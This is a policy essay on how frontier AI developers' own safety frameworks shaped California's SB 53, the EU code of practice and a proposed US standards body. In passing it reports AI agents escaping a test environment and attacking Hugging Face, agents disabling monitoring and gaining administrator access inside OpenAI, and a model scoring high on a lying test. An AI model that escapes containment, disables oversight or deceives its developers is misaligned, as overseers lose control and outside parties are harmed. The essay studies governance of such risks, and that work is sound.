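The holders of frontier AI are companies, and the rules they write apply mainly to themselves. These companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 the leading ones have published safety frameworks, which list the dangers a company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. A developer can adopt or change its framework without anyone else's agreement, whereas the superpowers needed other governments to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

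### How a framework works

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers several dangers, including that a model could carry out cyberattacks or help people do so. In the version in use at the start of 2026, a model reached the "High" threshold if it removed a bottleneck for attackers, for example by running a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target by itself. OpenAI's staff test new models with hacking exercises and simulated networks. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have safeguards in place before releasing it. An internal group of safety staff reviews the results and makes a recommendation, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

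In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on AI companies' conduct. In the introduction to its safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the safeguards that went with the classification, but on page 29 it conceded that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

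In its defence, OpenAI said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own over long periods, an ability it has no robust way to measure. Two outside critics, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the question before the release.

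### From company documents to public pledges

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of "if-then" commitments to put a certain safeguard in place, or pause, if a model had a certain dangerous ability. OpenAI published its framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

Later that month, companies at an AI summit in Seoul made the practice a promise to governments, agreeing to set thresholds for severe risks, publish frameworks, and hold back any model whose risks they judged unacceptable. Twenty companies have signed these Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, judges that the Seoul text probably came out of weeks of negotiation with the companies. It rates that text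 and a proposal by Anthropic as the lightest of the nine.

The most recent pledge is more general. In September 2026 King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland, and on 4 December he hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace to launch the ten Dumfries House Principles. Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says the principles grew out of confidential discussions that the foundation organized. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon contributed, as did people from government, universities and charities.

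The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, and for humans to stay responsible for the most consequential decisions. Developers are also supposed to make their models "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* says it is unclear whether any of this binds the companies, and the foundation says the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system. The king mentioned "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but the talks were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies objected to.

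The White House obtained more specific promises in September 2026, when the major developers agreed to a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They have until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluations, and until 31 January 2027 to set up internal controls and independent compliance committees. LaCasse writes that the consequences of missing the deadlines are unknown.

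### How the form became law

California's first attempt at a frontier AI law went well beyond what companies were already doing. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on auditors and operators of large computing clusters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after strong opposition from the industry. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

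Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener's second bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice. It passed the Assembly 59 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

The bill's sponsors were advocacy groups, not the companies. An analysis for the California Legislature names them as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. But the bill became weaker before it reached a final vote. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as "a pared-down successor" to SB 1047, without the shutdown requirement. Legislators also removed a power for the attorney general to make rules. In July 2025 they added a requirement for outside evaluators, but removed it before the final vote.

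CSIS found the same pattern in other states. It compared six state bills, the European code of practice, the Seoul commitments and the proposal that Anthropic had written for legislators. All nine would have companies write and publish a safety framework, and assess and reduce their models' risks. New York's RAISE Act originally also required outside evaluations, protected whistleblowers and barred companies from deploying models that were too dangerous, but the final text has none of these provisions. CSIS concludes that the most demanding bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". Illinois is a partial exception, since its 2026 law requires outside evaluations.

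Comparing texts gives good evidence of what legislators dropped but weaker evidence of why they dropped it. CSIS attributes some of the cuts to both industry opposition and worries that the rules were too prescriptive, without trying to separate the two. It also suggests a "lock-in effect", in which New York and Massachusetts moved toward California's milder text after it passed.

Another explanation is that the same people worked on most of these rules. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, co-wrote the California report and was a vice chair of one of the European code's working groups. CSIS describes a shared circle of companies, academics and civil society groups, with nobody from the Global South. This circle is close to what Haas called an epistemic community, except that some of its members work for the companies the rules cover.

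### What California's law fixes

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with revenue above $500 million a year. Because companies seldom publish how much computing they used, outsiders cannot easily tell which ones the law covers. CSIS used estimates from the research group Epoch AI and counted only three models above the computing threshold in May 2026, from xAI and OpenAI. But Anthropic had already published a document to comply with the law, so the count was probably too low.

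The law is concerned with "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), divides the decisions between the state and the large developers as follows:

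| Subject | What the law fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses them | Where they lie and which tests to run |
| Safeguards | The framework must describe how the company applies them and reviews them before release or extensive internal use | Which safeguards to use, and whether they are good enough |
| Outside evaluators | The company must describe its approach and report how far they were involved with each new model | Whether to use any |
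| Changes | Yearly review; the company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days | What to change, including whether to weaken it |
| Internal use | Summaries of risk assessments go to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months | Another reasonable schedule, if it tells the office in writing |
| Incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Whether an event meets the legal definition, in the first instance |
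| Publication | The framework and a report on each new model go on the company's website | What to redact for trade secrets or security, with a description of the reasons |

SB 53 goes further than the Seoul pledge by requiring a company to comply with the framework it writes. It also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher compares with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion. The law does not itself require any company to hold back a dangerous model.

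The public also sees less than the state does. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymized totals, starting in 2027.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a bad policy, and a late one may leave society exposed. SB 53 therefore relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to manage risk and disclose their evidence, and on government bodies to verify what they say. The report leaves open some basic questions, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

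California has gone much further in trusting companies than in verifying what they report. The state receives summaries that the companies write, and the law doesn't provide for inspections. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California needs better ways to evaluate models. Cambridge's DNA ordinance, by contrast, set up a committee to visit the laboratories.

Several people who worked on the Carnegie report have since changed jobs. One writer is now at the Office of Emergency Services, which helps carry out SB 53. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led the California report and is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on the Carnegie report, has joined OpenAI. These moves show how few people have the expertise that both regulators and companies want, but not that anyone's earlier advice was biased.

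### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic, which had endorsed the bill, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached. The more detailed policy remained voluntary. If Gallagher's reading is right, making a company's promises enforceable had the unintended effect of giving the company a reason to put fewer of them in the document the law covers.

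In February 2026 Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the central promise to pause development if the company could not meet its own safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model was dangerous could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors kept going. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

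Karnofsky's concern is serious, because people who are afraid to cross a threshold can corrupt the test for it. But that is at least as good a reason to have someone outside the company run the test as it is to drop the pause. Kaplan's argument is a case for a common rule, since a law that bound every developer would remove the disadvantage of pausing alone. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors paying for billion-dollar training runs would not tolerate limits on returns.

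If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been Anthropic's official framework, SB 53 would have required the company to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it would not have prevented the change.

After dropping the promise, Anthropic still decided in April 2026 not to release its Mythos model to the public, because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. It gave access only to vetted organizations. CSIS considers this consistent with the Seoul pledge, but notes that no authority could have required Anthropic to withhold the model and that another company might have chosen differently. The federal government did have one relevant power, export controls, which it used on 12 June to block non-US citizens' access to Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

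### How well companies have kept their pledges

By Gallagher's account, other companies kept their frameworks but did not always follow them. xAI published its full framework in August 2025, six months after its deadline under the Seoul commitments. The framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later xAI model scored 49 percent, just under the limit.

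Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update materially increases performance. On 12 February 2026 it released a new version of a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which scored 84.6 percent on a test of abstract reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro, the model Google said Deep Think ran on, had scored 31.1 percent. Google told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later added that it had done further safety checks. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Only Google could confirm this.

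Three groups have graded the companies more systematically, and CSIS summarizes their results:

- The Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.
- The Midas Project's tracker of the Seoul commitments gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.
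- SaferAI rated the companies' risk management, and the best of them scored 34 percent.

All three groups want stricter safety practices, and each chose its own criteria. SaferAI's score measures the quality of a company's practices rather than whether the company kept its word. The grades agree, but they are not fully independent evidence because the Midas Project produced both the tracker and Gallagher's cases. The more cautious International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts worked on, counted 12 companies that had published or updated frameworks in 2025. It found that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

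### The Hugging Face break-in and California's suit

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident on 21 July. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules.

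SB 53 defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report. Two require a death or an injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of AI agents could therefore attack another company without the developer having to tell the state.

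On 21 August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it. The company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It was the first major developer to propose how to fill this gap, which it had itself exposed. It defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. That definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack. It would not obviously cover another incident the state describes, in which agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI, but OpenAI also asked for rules to stop models from getting around a developer's own security.

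California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is based on two laws that apply to businesses of every kind, rather than on SB 53. They are the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices, and its law on public nuisance, the legal term for something that harms or endangers a whole community. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Bonta compared AI with cars and toys and said the law was simple: "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards."

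In its deception claim, the state alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested models in secure environments under constant oversight, while breaking its internal policies and missing signs that agents had already escaped. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the risky practices. A company's public statements about safety can therefore have legal consequences even where the AI law does not apply.

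Bonta still depends on OpenAI for many of the facts. The complaint's count of more than 80 times OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing comes from the company, as does the admission that agents inside OpenAI had disabled monitoring. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about.

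No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar escapes within days, but escapes at other labs do not show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or that it described them accurately.

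### Evidence of capture

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They showed the experts a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Most did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, though many worried about how much influence the industry had.

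These numbers measure what informed people believed, not how often the influence worked. The researchers found the experts partly through referrals and personal contacts, and showed them a list that may have prompted some answers. They contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose models, which helped the experts speak freely but left out the people with the most direct knowledge. The experts also named 14 different goals for regulation, so they might well have disagreed about which outcomes counted as capture. The interviews took place before either California bill reached the governor.

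By the definition Wei and colleagues use, SB 53 is a mixed case. Companies invented the safety frameworks it requires, and legislators removed a requirement for outside evaluations that would have checked the companies' work. But advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and OpenAI opposed it. Removing the evaluations was also not plainly against the public interest. CSIS, which favors binding rules, warns that the duties some bills place on evaluators could discourage the small independent groups that now do much of the evaluating.

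*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that lawmakers rushing to protect the public will expose it to regulatory capture. It argues that fast innovation, concentrated resources and an information gap between industry and regulators make AI especially prone to this. The risk is real, but SB 53 is poor evidence that established firms use regulation to keep out newcomers, the form of capture Stigler emphasized, because its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

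### The developers' reply

Developers can reply that lawmakers would have had little to work with if companies had not published their frameworks first. SB 53's findings support them, stating that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but also that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Gallagher, a critic, accepts that there was a reasonable case for letting companies lead, because they understood their systems best and regulation could not keep up. Ball argues that the law's lack of detailed prescriptions is a strength, since the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards.

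The critics' evidence also supports the developers' case. Gallagher could compare GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's framework because OpenAI had published both the framework and a report on the model. If xAI had not stated a limit of 50 percent, it would not have broken a commitment with a score of 71.9 percent.

But while the state has reason to learn from a published framework, it need not leave the thresholds and the checking to the company that wrote it. Checking alone would not be enough. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the framework requires so little.

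The seismologists who prepared the test ban could check each other's conclusions only after they shared full recordings instead of summaries. Under SB 53, California and the public get summaries. Of the American laws that CSIS compared, only Illinois's requires a developer to let an outside evaluator examine its compliance.

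## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

California lets each company decide what its safety framework requires. The European Union faced the same expertise gap, but it appointed thirteen independent experts to write the detailed rules and invited anyone with a stake in the subject to comment on the drafts. Their Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI came out on 10 July 2025.

### Why the law left the detail to a code

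The EU AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI apply to the most capable models, known as models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers, the companies that put such models on the European market, must test them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act does not specify who should run the tests or how many days a company has to report an incident.

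This vagueness was partly a political compromise. Negotiators settled the Act in December 2023 in a 36-hour session. According to *Coded for Privileged Access*, a 2025 report by the anti-lobbying campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the negotiators weakened most of the binding duties on general-purpose models and left important safeguards to a voluntary code. The vagueness also had a practical purpose, because legislators take years to amend a statute and officials can update a code much faster. The European Commission says it will review this one at least every two years.

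The Act gave providers a larger role in the drafting than outsiders. Article 56, reprinted in MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, allows officials to invite all providers to help draw up a code, while campaign groups, academics and other outsiders "may support the process".

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign. A company that signs can demonstrate compliance by following the code, and the Commission then concentrates on checking whether it does. Other companies have to show in some other way that they meet the Act. The Commission also promised that, in the first year, it would treat signatories that fell short as acting in good faith. But signing does not create a "presumption of conformity", as the law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out when the code appeared. Such a presumption would oblige regulators to assume that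 a signatory obeys the law unless they can show otherwise.

### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened the process on 30 July 2024. Its *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) invited providers, businesses that build on their models, copyright holders, civil society groups, academics and other independent experts. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening session online, and the Commission's final count was more than 1,400 participants.

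The AI Office also chose the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs, seeking experts with no financial interest in the outcome. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament. They were independent of the companies, though they relied on the AI Office for legal advice and organizational support. They divided the work among four groups, one on transparency and copyright and three on the most capable models.

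The drafting went through these stages:

- In September 2024 an opening consultation closed with 427 submissions.
- In November the chairs published a first draft and allowed two weeks for written comments. They received 354.
- In December they published a second draft, with comments due by 15 January. They received 336.
- In March 2025 they published a third draft and took comments until 30 March.
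- On 10 July the Commission published the final text, more than two months after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

After each draft, the working groups met online, and the chairs held separate workshops for model providers. The chairs also met representatives of EU governments and the European Parliament.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes notes from the chairs explaining what they had changed since the first draft and, in several cases, which kind of participant had asked for the change. The diplomats who drafted the Outer Space Treaty had avoided giving such explanations. The notes refer to "providers" and "other stakeholders" without naming companies, but readers can use them to trace some of the pressure on the text.

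### Three provisions, draft by draft

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Five risks, with automated research folded into loss of human oversight | Four risks, with discrimination made optional | The same four |
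| Outside evaluation before release | Required | Required only if the model might add new risk or the company lacks expertise, and if it can find an assessor | Required, with fewer ways out | Required, unless the model is comparably safe to an existing one or reasonable efforts find no evaluator |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents and near-misses | Serious incidents, with near-misses encouraged | Serious incidents and near-misses | Serious incidents, with deadlines that depend on severity |

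The list of risks became shorter, and the most disputed removal was discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become optional. The third draft made it optional, so signatories would have to consider it only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

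The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies worked from a common text, but weaker evidence that the chairs gave in to them, because there was also a legal argument for the change. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a cheap old model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a new one. The digital rights group CDT replied in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's definition expressly includes harm to fundamental rights, and that the Act's introductory text gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. The Act supports both readings, so the chairs made a political choice when they adopted the one the providers wanted.

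The chairs kept harmful manipulation on the mandatory list, although an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, had asked them to make it optional too. The paper argued that manipulation depends mostly on the product built around a model, so testing the model alone cannot measure it. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists manipulation among the four risks in the final code that need particular attention, and adds that signatories still have to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

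The first draft of the code required "sufficient independent expert testing" before a company released a model. Providers objected that there were too few qualified testers and that the rule might become a system of prior approval, while other participants wanted a stricter rule. In the second draft, the chairs recorded both views and added exceptions for providers, who could also reject an assessor's advice if they explained why.

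The rule then became stronger again. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, thought the third draft had weakened the safeguards overall but was pleased that companies would find it harder to exempt themselves from outside evaluation. Industry groups called the assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and the paper in the German register asked for them to be voluntary. There was a respectable legal argument for this, since the Act lets providers choose internal or external testing, but the requirement stayed in the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) explains that signatories must also give evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations and a version with the fewest safety measures.

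Under the two exceptions, the company itself initially decides whether a new model is comparably safe and whether the company has looked hard enough for an evaluator. The Anthropic policy that Karnofsky helped to design had put staff under pressure to find that models lacked dangerous abilities, and the first exception creates a similar temptation. Even so, the European rule requires much more of companies than California's, which makes outside evaluation optional.

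In the December draft, the chairs downgraded the reporting of near-misses to an encouragement, partly to fix an inconsistency in the first draft, and in March they made it a duty again. The industry paper then asked for its removal, arguing that the Act covers only confirmed incidents and that companies should spend their limited resources on those. The final code requires companies to report serious incidents, with deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health.

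Under the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), companies would have sent officials a safety report on each new model before releasing it. The second draft required the report only by the time of release. The chairs explained that providers had worried an earlier deadline might imply they needed permission to release a model.

The language also became softer. CAIDP, an American research group, counted thirty uses of "are encouraged" in the second draft. In the third, the chairs dropped the second draft's performance indicators, such as a 30-day limit for giving outside assessors access to a released model. On copyright, a duty to check whether other people's datasets were lawful became a duty to "make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". A nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry fought harder over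 copyright than over outside evaluation or reducing risks.

### The complaint about privileged access

In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl accused the Commission of giving technology companies "structural advantages". Their main evidence was the provider workshops. The reported invitation list included fifteen American companies, nearly half the total. About 350 other organizations could not attend, and sources told the campaigners that the organizers had not sent them the promised minutes.

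Everyone else took part through working groups. The European Commission described these as meetings where participants could give spoken feedback, question the chairs and answer polls. Campaigners say that participants submitted questions in advance through an app and voted for the ones they liked, and that the AI Office usually took the top ten. They also say that participants could not unmute themselves and sometimes had to apply to speak before they had seen the document under discussion. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants and never got one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked people up afterward to find allies.

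Google made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders heavily outweighed the model developers. The other stakeholders did have more participants, but a company in a small private workshop has more chance to argue a point than one of a thousand people watching a video call, and the developers could also attend the larger meetings.

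The short deadlines were also hardest on groups that relied on one or two people to follow the whole process. An anonymous participant said the big companies had more policy staff than all the civil society groups combined. Wagner's warning about information capture applies here, because an open process that produced more than 1,600 written submissions favored those who had the resources to read the drafts, respond to them and return for the next round.

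In its description of the process, the European Commission justified this by calling providers the code's "main addressees". The companies know how their tests work and what a safeguard would cost, and they may speak more freely without competitors' critics listening. These are sound reasons to hold the workshops, but they do not explain why the organizers couldn't give everyone else a summary.

The chairs did not answer the campaigners point by point in the drafts, but they defended their work as independent, transparent and open to everyone's comments. They planned a workshop for civil society after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the free-speech group Article 19 said the organizers told participants that only minor changes were still possible. The chairs wrote in a statement that the final safety chapter had required "difficult trade-offs" and that they believed it was the best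 framework of its kind in the world.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and the research institute CEPS had Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying members. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman in June. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. But the campaigners' sources said the consultants reviewed or summarized written comments for the drafters, which is a sensitive job when some of the comments come from the consultants' own clients.

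In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published on 30 June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the text neared completion. When the code appeared, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, recommended it to companies. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted her as saying, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs."

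Some of the campaigners' evidence comes from anonymous insiders, and their report appeared before the final text, which kept provisions on both outside evaluation and manipulation. Open consultation with independent chairs gave outsiders more influence than they had over California's law, and it worked best where outsiders had a clear demand and the chairs agreed with it. But outsiders did not get equal access, and unlike the Cambridge citizens' board, they could not hear both sides argue in the same room.

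Some participants wondered whether to stay, and Reporters Without Borders walked out. One civil society representative said that staying let the Commission "rubber stamp" the process, but that leaving might make the code even weaker.

### Who signed

The code was voluntary and needed signatures, so companies could bargain over whether to sign. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on whether it would sign. Euronews (2025) reported that the American government sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the big providers stayed out, and that the drafters would therefore concede "enough to get them to sign".

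Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral signed the code in August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the copyright rules as overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

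Meta refused to sign the code, but it must still obey the AI Act in Europe and justify its own method of complying, whereas a country that rejects the nuclear ban treaty has no duties under it. The companies' threat not to sign was therefore weaker than it sounded. The Commission could have accepted fewer signatures and enforced the Act directly, although it would then have had to judge each company's methods case by case with a small staff.

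### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model and evaluate it, order a company to correct a problem, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials can also restrict a model's sale in Europe. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

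The AI Office has these powers, which California lacks, but few people to use them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). By October the Commission faced criticism at home over the pace and resources of enforcement, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026). Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which wants stricter rules. The same newsletter reports that Virkkunen, speaking at a conference about American opposition to international AI rules, said the EU would keep enforcing its own.

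The code's first test came in July, before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. EU officials learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. It is debatable whether the code's duty to report serious incidents covers an attack by experimental models during testing. A clear duty to report near-misses would have left less room for argument.

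On 24 August the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties. Mätzler's firm represents providers, and he describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office has also opened channels for public complaints, for businesses that build on the models, and for whistleblowers, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

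Signatories send the office their safety frameworks and a report on each of their most capable models. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the first draft would have had companies publish both documents with sensitive passages removed, whereas the final code has them publish summaries. Just before enforcement began, OpenAI published its own account of how its work matches the code, according to Daws (2026) in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. Outsiders can read what OpenAI chose to describe, but only officials can compare it with the full reports. This is still an improvement on California, where officials, like the public, get only summaries.

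### The standards that will replace the code

The drafters called the code a bridge until Europe has technical standards for general-purpose models. Under the Act, following an official European standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity, which signing the code does not.

The people who write standards are a different group from those who wrote the code. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, run a joint AI committee, JTC 21. National standards institutes send the experts and cast the votes. Organizations representing consumers and trade unions may take part but cannot vote. By campaigners' count in early 2025, more than half of the committee's members worked for companies or consultancies. Nobody has to invite a thousand outsiders to comment on each draft. A small charity would struggle to pay someone to attend technical meetings for several years.

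So far the committee has worked mainly on rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. It missed its original April 2025 deadline, and the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The standards for general-purpose models are further off. The code will therefore probably last longer than its drafters expected, but whoever writes its replacement can reopen questions that the chairs settled against the companies, including outside evaluation.

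The companies have a good argument for writing the rules themselves. In response to that summer's hacking incidents, which had drawn the attention of governments, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued in September 2026 that fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could deal with cybersecurity risks and prevent a "race to the bottom" (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). Industry practice does move faster than a standards committee, and competitors that agree on a common rule have less reason to cut corners.

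The code's history is a reason for caution about who should decide the content of such a rule. When the chairs asked companies about mandatory outside evaluation, the industry paper in the German register proposed making it optional. Google DeepMind and Anthropic may want something stricter, and Anthropic has supported some binding rules. But the European requirement exists because people without a financial interest wrote it. AI companies are now planning their own standards authority in the United States.

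## The AI companies' planned standards authority and the rival bills in Congress

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a new American body to test the most powerful AI models before companies release them. He wanted it to work like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices stockbrokers under a government agency's supervision. By late September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to found such a body themselves, with no government agency supervising it.

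### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis argued that commercial and national rivalry was pushing AI forward faster than anyone could understand it. He wanted a standards body to decide which models count as "Frontier-class", using benchmark tests it would keep updating. Companies with such models would share new ones with the body up to 30 days before release.

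Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whichever country it came from. Less capable models from startups or universities would be exempt.

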